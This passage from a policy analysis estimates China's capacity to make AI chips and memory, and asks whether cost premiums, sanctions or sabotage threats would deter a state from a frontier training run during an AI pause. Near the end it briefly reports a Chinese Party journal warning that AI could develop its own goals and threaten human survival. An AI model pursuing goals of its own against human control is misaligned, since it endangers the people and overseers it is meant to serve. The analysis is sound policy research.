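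Both views can be right, because Ascend chips share SMIC's advanced lines with phone processors and other companies' AI chips. In 2025 SMIC gave only a small part of that capacity to Ascend chips, because smaller phone chips had better yields and made more business sense. A state could order SMIC to make Ascend chips instead. Phone buyers would lose out, but the state would not have to wait for a new factory.

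The lithography machines themselves would be much harder to replace. Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) describes a new machine from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which says its equipment has helped process more than 10 million wafers in Chinese factories. But the new machine is dry, and factories normally print the finest layers of a 7 nm chip with immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

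### The memory bottleneck

HBM is harder to redirect because China makes so little of it. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for all the processors SMIC could produce. They expected about 300,000 with Chinese memory alone. They also point out that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or on access to TSMC. Beijing also seems to consider the memory shortage worse than the processor shortage.

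Epoch AI assumes that HBM stays the main limit through 2028. Its forecast for Chinese-made HBM depends mostly on CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of the resulting memory in 2026 and 65 per cent in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. Epoch AI also adds a tenth as much from a smaller company, XMC, and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip.

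If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would grow to about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, still only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. The 2026 figure falls by a factor of four when Epoch AI allows for when CXMT adds wafers and how long a chip takes to finish.

Even the lower figure may be too high. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* found that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT had sent samples of a recent type, HBM3E, to several chip designers and planned limited production by the end of the year. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its HBM3E worked, compared with about 70 per cent at the South Korean manufacturer SK Hynix. XMC began building an HBM line in February 2024 but has no confirmed production. If Epoch AI is right about the 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese memory, CXMT must have made far more HBM than Tom's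 Hardware found.

More government money would not obviously help CXMT, which made a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. It needs better yields and the right equipment. Raising its yield from 25 to 70 per cent would give it 2.8 times as much HBM from the same number of wafers, but that takes engineers time and practice.

The state could also order CXMT to make HBM instead of ordinary memory. The company might resist, because its main business had a gross margin of about 85 per cent in the first half of the year, and few products with a 25 per cent yield could match that. Patel and colleagues thought that less than half of CXMT's wafers could produce tens of millions of HBM stacks a year. But an order from Beijing would not supply the tools needed to convert CXMT's ordinary production lines, which the company had not yet installed in 2025.

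### Packaging and the next chips

Packaging, in which a factory joins the processors and memory into one chip, is a smaller obstacle. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. CXMT is also spending at least $2.5 billion on an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai that it aims to finish by the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of packages work when it calculates how many 910Cs Huawei's stockpile could support. If packaging became the tightest limit, Epoch AI's forecasts of output would be too high.

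Huawei's next training chip could make the memory shortage worse. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the Ascend 960DT will arrive in the first quarter of 2027. It carries up to 288 gigabytes of HBM, three times as much as the version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026. If the new chip is twice as fast, as Huawei plans, the same supply of HBM would provide a third less computing power than it does in that version of the 950DT. Huawei could put less memory in each chip, but it would then suit fewer jobs.

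Huawei has also cut its next large system, the Atlas 960, from a planned 15,488 chips to 4,096, according to 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026). Experts cited in the article blame limited production capacity and HBM supply, but the cut is weak evidence of a shortage because a smaller system may simply work better. Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, has admitted more directly that the company doesn't have enough capacity to meet demand even inside China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

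The outlook for 2030 is better. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese factories process 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30 per cent of them for HBM, which is 18 times the number used for HBM at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but it would match the theoretical computing power of 85 to 125 clusters for the Grok 4-sized run. Epoch AI calls this a rough scenario, partly because Huawei has not published the speed or memory of the chip on which the scenario depends.

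### Foreign parts

Huawei's past output is a poor guide to what it could make under a strict coalition, because much of it contained foreign parts. Patel and colleagues say that TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei in violation of export controls. Huawei bought them through another company, Sophgo. Each 910C uses two dies, so these were enough for about 1.4 million chips. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of these dies by mid-2026.

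China acquired about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and South Korea's Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them. Seven million arrived in the month between the announcement of the American controls in December 2024 and the date companies had to comply. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use the last of this stockpile in 2026.

Without stockpiled or smuggled HBM, Huawei's output for 2026 would fall from 1.5 million chips to about 990,000, and the number suited to large training runs would fall from 750,000 to 240,000. Even those 240,000 are uncertain, since Huawei has not said who makes the memory in its 950DT. According to unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026), Huawei also plans to use a considerable share of Samsung and SK Hynix memory in the 960DT, which suggests that it does not expect to have enough Chinese HBM.

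A state could try to smuggle in more HBM. The memory for 280,000 950DTs would cost about $400 million at Epoch AI's low price of $15 a gigabyte, or $1.6 billion at four times that price. A large state could easily pay either. But those chips would need three and a half times as much HBM as Epoch AI expects smugglers to supply for the 950DT in 2026, and only three companies outside China make advanced HBM. If those companies' governments joined a pause and watched HBM shipments, the holdout might find no seller.

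Even a very large smuggling operation would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that if smugglers brought in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to Huawei in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, Huawei's output would reach 11 per cent of Nvidia's. It considers a flow that large implausible.

Some of the equipment around the chips may be foreign too. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei used shell companies to have TSMC make its network switches and server processors, and was stockpiling switches. If SMIC had to make them, it would have less capacity for Ascends. The US rule of November 2026 makes it harder to use TSMC this way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chip factories must normally presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is restricted, and that the rule leaves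 them fewer ways to show otherwise.

Chinese factories also need foreign tools to expand. According to Epoch AI, some of the equipment for thinning, stacking and bonding chips is still free of export controls, and much of it comes from Japan, Austria and the Netherlands. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. A strict coalition would stop these sales. The forecasts for 2028 and 2030 assume that Chinese memory factories keep growing, so those forecasts would probably be too high if China were the holdout.

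### One training run and one year's supply

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, so the Grok 4-sized run would occupy 88 per cent of the year's supply for half a year. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, it could not make enough chips for the run. China has the money for the run, but would have to divert almost all new training chips from other users to carry it out.

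Some Huawei AI chips ordered in the autumn of 2026 may not arrive until the second half of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026).

The state could also use older chips. Cunningham estimates that a 910C trains about as fast as a 950DT, and Huawei has made roughly a million 910Cs since the start of 2025. More than 1,000 of its 384-chip CloudMatrix systems are already in use at Chinese banks, hospitals, factories and internet companies, and the run would need about 730. A coalition can't take these chips back, so even a sudden, complete embargo would leave China with enough for at least one large run. But China could not replace the chips as they failed, and the next run would depend on new production.

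Supply is much tighter for a whole programme. A one-year programme would need about 700,000 Ascends, nearly all the training chips Huawei will make in 2026. With only the 240,000 that have Chinese memory, the programme would take almost three years.

At present, money alone can't buy enough chips to meet the larger targets. Matching the training power of a one-gigawatt Nvidia cluster takes four to five million Ascends, at least 12 times Huawei's 2026 output of 950DTs. The cost of such a cluster at m = 5 is therefore hypothetical until late in the decade.

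### What LongCat 2.0 proves

The largest training run reported on Chinese chips is that of Meituan's LongCat 2.0. Cunningham estimates its size from the usual rule that training takes six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. (Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.) LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses an average of only 48 billion for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens:

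6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This figure is rough because the rule leaves out some of the computation. Grok 4's training took about 50 times the estimated amount. At the same speed, Meituan's 50,000 chips would take about four and a half years to complete a run that size.

Meituan adapted the model to its weak chips. It divided the work among them in six ways and arranged them in groups of up to 48 machines, with fast connections inside each group. The company says this arrangement raised training speed by about 30 per cent.

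Outsiders cannot confirm that the training run went as smoothly as Meituan claims. The company disclosed the run's length and utilisation, but not how often chips failed or how much time it lost to saving progress and restarting. It has not named the chip, saying only that each one had less memory than the 80 gigabytes of Nvidia's H800, which is why Cunningham suspects Huawei's 64-gigabyte 910B. Independent tests place LongCat near smaller American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well behind the leading models.

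"Domestic" may also overstate how much of the hardware was made in China. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei depended on TSMC dies and foreign memory in 2024 and 2025. If Meituan used 910Bs from those years, many probably contained foreign parts. LongCat is therefore good evidence that Chinese engineers can run 50,000 weak chips together, but weaker evidence that the country's factories could supply those chips under an embargo.

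### What a government can order

A government can assign chips to one project, while a company that wants more has to outbid others or wait. Chips are already being concentrated on a smaller scale, through purchases rather than government orders. DeepSeek planned in September to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report cited by ServerNews. That is half of the 2026 supply estimated by Epoch AI. If all those chips worked together, DeepSeek could finish a training run the size of Kimi K3's in about two weeks and one the size of Grok 4's in a little under 11 months.

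Beijing had not concentrated its chip supply further by late 2026. One of the first 950DT clusters, in the southern city of Shantou, serves customers abroad. It cost about 1 billion yuan, enough for at most 4,000 cards at Huawei's September price, so it diverts very few chips from any national project. Even so, a government that thought a frontier model was decisive would probably not allocate scarce training chips to foreign users.

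Chips from other Chinese companies could run experiments and finished models, freeing some Ascends for the main training run. Cunningham counts about 142,000 chips that Cambricon shipped in 2025 and roughly 60,000 more from Iluvatar CoreX and Biren. Where these chips are slower than Ascends, it would take more than one of them to free each Ascend.

The state can also be patient. The same run needs fewer chips if it lasts longer:

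| Length of run | Ascends needed | Share of all 950DTs made in 2026 | Share of those with Chinese memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 560,000 | 175% | 233% |
| 180 days | 280,000 | 88% | 117% |
| 360 days | 140,000 | 44% | 58% |
| 720 days | 70,000 | 22% | 29% |

A two-year training run may still be a bad choice, because the state would have no model to use until it finished. It would often do better to start later, with more and faster chips. The delay matters less during a pause.

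The third option is to give ordinary users less computing. If half of a country's AI chips serve users, as at OpenAI, closing those services would double the supply for research, and halving them would raise it by 50 per cent. But many of China's serving chips are 950PRs, which are poor at training. Closing DeepSeek's services would also free few chips. Cunningham thinks 16,000 Ascends could handle all its users, which is less than 6 per cent of what the Grok 4-sized run needs. The state would have to take chips from much larger companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, and from the businesses that depend on them. Germany did something similar when it cut civilian petrol by 88 per cent, but that was during a war.

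Using all three methods, China could probably complete one Grok 4-sized run with the chips it already has. It could run 365 of its CloudMatrix systems together for a year and leave the other 600 or more at their present work. The 365 systems would be difficult to move to one place and would need about 200 megawatts of power. The main uncertainty is whether 140,000 Ascend chips can train one model together, because the largest number anyone has reported is Meituan's 50,000.

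### Building more factories

None of these measures increases the number of chips China makes each year, which requires new factories. CXMT was installing tools at its Shanghai memory factory in the second half of 2026 and expects volume production in 2027. Yangtze Memory registered its third factory in September 2025 and plans to start production in late 2026 or 2027, with half of the output eventually going to ordinary memory. XMC has no confirmed HBM production almost three years after it began building. A new plant therefore takes roughly one to three years to start production when the owner can buy foreign tools, and good yields come later.

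SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told reporters in November 2026 that the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. After that, he said, the supply of AI memory may match demand, but processors may still be scarce. This agrees with Epoch AI's view that memory will gradually stop being Huawei's main problem and the weakness of its processors will matter more.

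If the forecasts for Chinese HBM are right, the run that would use most of the 950DT supply in 2026 would use only about a seventh of Huawei's output in 2028. China could then train such a model without taking chips from most other users. The shortage would therefore delay a single run of that size by perhaps two years.

An early, strict embargo on chipmaking tools could make the delay much longer. Chinese factories would have to expand with the machines they had already bought, keep them running without foreign parts, and wait for domestic replacements. They have stockpiled equipment for this, but nobody outside China seems to know how long the stockpile would last.

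Other holdouts would have fewer options. A country without its own advanced chip factories could try to buy from Huawei, but Huawei gives Chinese customers priority and supplies only a few buyers abroad. If China had joined the pause, Huawei would presumably not sell to a holdout at all. Such a state would have to rely on chips it already owned or could smuggle, however much it was willing to pay.

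## Whether a cost premium would deter a determined state

Suppose a state has the money for a frontier model and can get the chips. It still has to decide whether the model is worth the price. On a simple rule, the state proceeds if

pV > mC + R

Here V is what success would be worth to the state, p is the probability of success, and C is the cost of the project on the best chips. R is the expected cost of retaliation, such as sanctions or sabotage. It equals the damage multiplied by the chance that the retaliation happens. Rearranging gives the highest premium the state would tolerate:

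m* = (pV − R) ÷ C

### How high a premium the state would tolerate

Nobody knows what a frontier model would be worth to the Chinese government, so any figure for that value, V, is an assumption. If V is $198 billion, or 1 per cent of China's GDP, and the chance of success is one in ten, the expected gain is $19.8 billion. Nvidia chips for a training run the size of Grok 4's cost about $1.2 billion, so without retaliation the state would accept paying up to about 16 times as much (m*). A premium of two to five times would not stop it, nor would the seven to nine times implied by Huawei's September prices.

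Retaliation with an expected cost of $15 billion would leave $4.8 billion of that gain, and m* would fall to about 4. A one-gigawatt cluster costs $32 billion on the best chips, more than the expected gain, so the state would not build it even at m = 1.

With the earlier experiments included, the chips for a one-year programme could cost $5.7 billion on Nvidia hardware, and m* drops to 3.5. A two- to fivefold premium could then determine whether the state goes ahead.

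The rule can also give the smallest V that would justify each project. If p is 0.1 and nobody retaliates, success has to be worth at least this share of one year's GDP to China:

| Project | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for one final run | 0.06% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| One-year programme with experiments | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| One-gigawatt cluster | 1.6% | 4.8% | 8.1% |
| A leading laboratory's compute for a year | 2.5% | 7.6% | 13% |

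These are one-off totals, so 8 per cent could mean an extra 1 per cent of GDP a year for eight years. The chance of success may also be better than one in ten, especially for a cluster that can train several models. If it were one in two (p = 0.5), the cluster at m = 5 would need to bring in only 1.6 per cent of GDP.

A government that thought AI decisive would probably put V far higher. If V were 10 per cent of GDP, m* would be 165 for the run and about 6 for the cluster. The $15 billion threat, which made a large difference earlier, would lower these figures by less than a tenth.

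### Delay, repeated payments and other uses of the money

So far p has stayed the same whatever the premium, but worse chips also make the model late. Suppose each one-point rise in m adds six months, because the state has to wait for more chips and adapt more software. A premium of five then costs two years, about as long as the memory shortage might delay a large Chinese run. Suppose also that in an open race, each year of delay halves the chance that the model arrives in time to be useful. Then:

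p = 0.1 × 0.5^((m − 1)/2)

At m = 3, the chance of success is 5 per cent, and the expected gain of $9.9 billion exceeds the run's $3.6 billion cost. At m = 5, the chance is 2.5 per cent, and the expected gain of about $5 billion is less than the $6 billion cost. The highest tolerable premium, m*, falls from about 16 to 4.7, even without retaliation. If each year of delay reduced the chance of success by only a tenth, as it might in a pause, m* would be about 10.

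In a race, the state also has to pay for each new generation of models. McGuire estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If a dollar buys 49 per cent more computing each year, the cost of a run grows about 2.8-fold a year. Starting at $1.2 billion, the next three runs would cost $3.4 billion, $9.5 billion and $27 billion on the best chips. If each model offered the same expected gain of $19.8 billion, a state with the best chips would stop before the fourth run, and a state paying five times as much per run would stop before the third.

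The state would give up even sooner if it had to keep pace through all four runs to gain anything. Together, the runs would cost $41 billion on the best chips and $205 billion at m = 5. But later models should be more capable, and if V rose as fast as the cost of a run, a state willing to pay for the first run would be willing to pay for the fourth.

Another objection is that the state could put the money to better use. If its best alternative returned $3 in benefits per dollar, the training run would have to return at least as much, and m* would fall from 16 to 5.5. One alternative, which Chinese planners talk about a lot, is using the chips to run AI services in factories and hospitals.

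### What the rule leaves out

Real governments don't weigh every dollar equally. A leadership that fears falling behind might pay more than $19.8 billion for a one-in-ten chance of gaining $198 billion, while a finance ministry with a large deficit might refuse to pay even $9.9 billion for the same chance. If the benefit is mostly military, the companies that bear the cost may gain little.

The rule also counts the whole purchase price against one run. If the state had other work for the Nvidia chips afterwards, it could count only the wear on them, about $140 million, which would raise m* to about 140.

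The rule compares one project with doing nothing, and its most serious omission is that a state can choose a smaller project. The chips for a run the size of Kimi K3's would cost about $540 million at Epoch AI's assumed Ascend price. A state that found the Grok 4-sized run too expensive would probably do something like this smaller run instead, so a high premium is more likely to shrink its AI programme than to end it.

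### Whether China's leaders think AI is decisive

Participants in the American debate often assume that V is enormous. The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China’s plan to beat America in the AI race* cites Barath Harithas of CSIS, who says American planners expect a "100-year dynasty" for the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, one reason is the idea that AI will soon do AI research, and that whoever automates that research first would keep pulling ahead.

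If Xi Jinping believed this, almost no premium would deter him. He has called AI a strategic technology, and in April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China had to "win superiority" in it, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He also wanted the country to concentrate on mastering advanced chips and basic software. But the same summary includes an instruction to officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications", and most of it concerns industry, education and regulation.

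Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the fullest case that Beijing is pursuing AGI. It traces the aim from a 2017 national plan that listed more general AI among its research goals, to an AGI institute founded in Beijing in 2020, to the August 2025 AI+ policy for spreading AI through the economy. On this account, frontier research and wide use support each other, so evidence that Beijing is pursuing one doesn't suggest that it has neglected the other.

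That last point is fair, but some of the evidence is weak. The AI+ policy promotes software agents and models for industry, which amount to a national AGI target only if they are read as "applied AGI", as the Jamestown Foundation does. Provincial competitions with "general AI" in their names don't show that national leaders would pay five times the price for a larger training run.

China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, adopted in March 2026, is the first major national policy document to mention AGI explicitly, according to Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*. However, the plan commits only to "explore" ways of developing AGI, which Trivium China takes as a sign that Beijing isn't convinced that ever-larger models are the only route. The plan also calls for feasibility studies of very large computing clusters, but it doesn't commit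 to building them.

The plan's language on chips is much stronger. It calls for "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits and several other technologies, so Beijing has committed itself more firmly to making chips than to training any particular model. The plan also prioritises the army's move towards "intelligentised" warfare, with AI and autonomous systems, according to the defence publisher Janes. That could raise V considerably, although drones probably don't need the largest models.

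Many analysts think Beijing cares most about the wide use of AI. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials as focused on AI that they can monitor and steer throughout the economy. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* describes the Five-Year Plan as putting broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. The Wire China reports that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that top leaders have not made AGI a national target. Panellists at a Davos discussion, summarised in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, broadly agreed that China treats AI as a way to raise productivity across the economy.

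Xi's most important public statement on AI fits this view. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) called AI a "new engine of world economic growth" and spoke mostly about openness, industry and help for developing countries. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, argues in the conference report by Graylin and colleagues that this outlook implies that a lead of a few months is not decisive. A speech to foreign guests is a poor guide to what leaders believe in private, but this one is some evidence because the domestic documents have much the same emphasis.

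China's emphasis on applications may itself be a result of the chip shortage. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the country's focus on efficiency, adoption and physical products partly to policy and partly to necessity, since its companies can't match American computing power. A government with few good chips has a reason to say that the largest models aren't what matters. If the premium fell to 1, meaning no extra cost, Beijing might become more interested in them.

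Brookings names DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's Eddie Wu as Chinese executives who talk about AGI as a turning point in history, which it says is uncommon. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and suggests that Chinese companies are coming to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. According to Graylin, Chinese laboratories generally take AGI to mean a system "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one of several long-term goals. A government that shared this view would value such a system highly, but wouldn't expect the first country to build it to dominate the rest.

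Beijing's choices suggest that V is moderate. Enough H200s for a Grok 4-sized run would cost about $3 billion, yet Beijing left about seven times that many waiting in Hong Kong. If p is 0.1 and Beijing saw no other drawback to importing them, V would be below $30 billion, or 0.15 per cent of GDP. But Beijing also wanted to protect its chip industry, so V could be much higher.

### When success is frightening

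V could also be negative. Suppose a successful run has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs China a year's GDP. The expected loss is $198 billion, which cancels the benefit assumed above. A government that believed this wouldn't train the model even on free chips, unless it expected somebody else to build one anyway.

Chinese leaders have begun to mention such dangers. Xi's July speech called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, says in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech that this was his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. She doubts it shows concern about the risks Western AI safety researchers have in mind. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further, publishing a warning that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival, according to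 jacquesthibs. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

The laboratories seem less worried about loss of control. Graylin found that it was largely absent from their priorities and that regulators were mainly concerned with controlling information, so the fear seems too weak to hold China back now. It could still matter in a pause, because a coalition that persuaded Beijing of the danger would lower V at very little cost.

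### Denial, punishment and raising a rival's costs

In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways to discourage an opponent. Deterrence by denial convinces the opponent that the attempt will probably fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that the resulting harm will outweigh the gain, even if the attempt succeeds. In the decision rule, denial lowers p and punishment raises R.

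A cost premium does not directly deter a state by denial or by punishment. It raises the training cost, mC, but a state that pays can still have its model. The premium amounts to denial only if the state can't get enough chips at any price, or if the delay makes the model useless. An embargo already in force is also a weak form of punishment, because it continues even if the state gives up its frontier project. It gives the state a reason to stop only if stopping would ease the embargo.

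Military planners call an effort to make a rival spend more a cost-imposing strategy. Thomas Mahnken's *Cost-Imposing Strategies* (2014) describes ways to push a competitor into expensive or unproductive responses during a long peacetime rivalry. Such a strategy can work even if the competitor never backs down. The usual example is the American bomber force of the Cold War. Bombers that could fly beneath radar gave the Soviet Union a reason to spend heavily on air defence, which left less money for missiles aimed at the United States.

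By that standard, chip controls succeed if they cost China more than they cost the United States and its allies. Nvidia loses sales, and the Netherlands and Japan lose customers for their chipmaking machines. The comparison with Soviet air defences is flawed because those had little other use, whereas a Chinese memory factory makes something China needs anyway. If the premium pushes China to build an industry that later competes with American suppliers, some of its extra spending will have been an investment.

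The more decisive a state thinks AI is, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. With V at 1 per cent of GDP, p at 0.1 and m at 5, an expected penalty of about $14 billion would deter the Grok 4-sized run. With V at 10 per cent, the figure is $192 billion, and if the state sees only a one-in-five chance that the coalition will carry out its threat, the penalty itself has to be $960 billion. Threats of that size against a nuclear-armed trading power are hard to believe. Denial has an advantage against a very determined state, because no value of V makes up for a p close to zero.

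### What sanctions have achieved

Economic sanctions are the most likely form of punishment, and their record on important questions is poor. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, 2007) scored 204 episodes from the First World War to 2000. It rated how far the target changed its policy and how much the sanctions contributed, each from one to four, and multiplied the two ratings. A score of 9 or more counted as a success, so sanctions could succeed without achieving everything the sender wanted.

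About a third of the sanctions episodes succeeded. Sanctions worked in half of the attempts to win modest changes, such as the release of a prisoner, but in only 21 per cent of attempts to stop a military adventure. The rate was 31 per cent for attempts to weaken a target's military potential, the goal closest to that of chip controls. Asking a state to give up a technology it considers decisive belongs with the difficult cases.

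Robert Pape thought even these rates were far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he reviewed the 40 cases, out of 115, that an earlier edition had counted as successes, and accepted only five. He attributed 18 to the use of force, found that the target made no real concession in eight, excluded six as trade disputes, and judged three impossible to decide. Pape argued that nationalism makes modern states willing to endure a lot of hardship, and that outside pressure often strengthens their rulers.

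Pape asked whether economic pressure works alone. A coalition that combined sanctions with threats of sabotage or force might get what it wants, but he would rightly not count that as a success for sanctions. His study also provides little evidence about restrictions meant to limit what a state can do, because these can succeed even if the target remains defiant.

Both studies also miss states that gave in before anyone imposed sanctions. Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), argues that the threat of American sanctions has kept states that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes. The record of sanctions looks bad because the states that went ahead mostly had little to lose. South Korea, which depended on the United States, dropped a plan in 1976 to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, under American and Canadian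 pressure. A holdout that relied on the coalition for trade or protection might give way too. China would be a hard case because it has a large economy and has long prepared for American pressure.

### Export controls as a way to buy time

The main defenders of export controls don't claim that a premium will deter China. McGuire, who supports the controls, says their aim is to make the American lead as large as possible by hindering China's ability to train and run models at scale. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) opposed the sale of Nvidia's B30A largely because the 20 per cent premium on a cluster of those chips "could be easily covered by state subsidies".

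The Institute for Progress measures success by the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, so a policy can succeed without changing Beijing's mind. It estimated that in 2026 American companies would acquire 31 times as much computing power as Chinese companies if the United States sold no AI chips to China and nobody smuggled any. Moderate smuggling would reduce the ratio to about 12, and unrestricted B30A sales would reduce it to less than 4.

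McGuire estimated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. By that estimate, refusing the sales would delay China's access to that much computing power by at least two to three years. This is plausible as an estimate of supply, but the quality of Chinese models also depends on software and on what developers can copy.

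Delay is valuable only if somebody uses the time. In an open race, the leading country can use the time to build better models and defences against Chinese models, but it can also waste it. A policy of delay also has to keep working year after year, as the rival's factories improve and its engineers learn.

Both defenders of the controls underestimated how much Beijing would sacrifice in the short run. McGuire called China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, and the Institute for Progress expected Chinese restrictions on Nvidia to be brief or limited if Beijing cared about falling further behind. Beijing then got permission to buy the much better H200 and rationed that too. Although this doesn't show that the controls failed, it suggests that Beijing will accept a delay in AI for the sake of its chip industry, so the prospect of delay may not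 deter it.

### Whether denial speeds up substitution

Critics reply that controls create the industry they are supposed to hold back. Weeks after American sanctions nearly closed the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, Xi told scientists that China could not obtain, buy or beg for core technologies. Loke presents this as the start of a long effort to move the most vulnerable parts of the supply chain to China. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the Five-Year Plan adds that controls are pushing China towards policies for using its computing power more efficiently.

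In the decision rule, the critics expect m to fall faster under an embargo than under continued trade. Efficient software also lowers C, because the same ability then takes less computing. Graylin and colleagues set out the argument that these gains are permanent, whereas Washington can reverse its controls at any time. But Graylin concludes that the controls impose measurable costs and that China has not cleanly evaded them at the frontier. He thinks further tightening would achieve less and less.

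Critics of the export controls are persuasive about software, because developers adapt it to Huawei's chips mainly when they can't get Nvidia's. Their case is weaker on factories, because China wanted its own chips anyway and began its Big Fund for the chip industry eight years before the 2022 controls. The Institute for Progress also points out that China can reserve part of its market for domestic chips regardless of which chips the US allows companies to export.

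More important for deterrence, a coalition that has already imposed an embargo can no longer threaten one. A state already cut off has much less to lose from starting a forbidden training run than a state that buys most of its chips from the coalition. The coalition would therefore have the most leverage over a holdout that had depended on its chips until the pause began. But that trade would also leave the holdout with a large stock of good chips, and a state that planned to defy the pause could buy as many as possible beforehand.

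### An enforced pause

Advocates of a pause don't rely on the cost premium either. Scher and colleagues combine training limits with chip monitoring to make a forbidden run hard to hide. Their draft agreement also lets members take protective action against dangerous AI development, beginning with measures such as trade restrictions and extending to sabotage or destroying hardware.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a strategy that relies on threats and does not need a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that any state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The rivals would start with spying and covert interference,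 move on to open cyberattacks, and if necessary bomb data centres. They also call for tighter control of chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states.

Despite the name, much of this is denial. Sabotaging a training run lowers p, while the fear of losing a data centre worth billions raises R. Older chips would make sabotage easier. For the same run, an Ascend cluster needs nearly ten times as many chips as a cluster of Nvidia GB300s and draws about three times the power, so its power lines and cooling equipment make it easier to find, and it has more parts to attack.

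The premium also makes it riskier to train slowly. A holdout can save money by running fewer chips for longer, but each extra month gives its opponents another chance to stop the run. If they have a 5 per cent chance of stopping it in any month, the run has a 74 per cent chance of continuing for six months and only a 29 per cent chance of continuing for two years. A state could respond by dividing the run among several hidden sites, but this would slow the training further and raise m again.

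The coalition may have to carry out its threats, and bombing a data centre in China could start a war between nuclear powers. Beijing knows that the coalition would hesitate. Nuclear deterrence also concerns attacks that everyone can see, whereas a large training run looks much like ordinary commercial computing. Threats of cyberattack are more credible because cyberattacks are less likely to start a war, but a competent state can repair the damage and try again, so they may only delay the run. The coalition could threaten force more credibly against a weaker holdout such as Iran, for which the cost of the run would already be a serious obstacle.

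No such coalition existed in late 2026. Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, but no written statement recorded the agreement. Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, so a pause has some political support, but far too little to enforce one.

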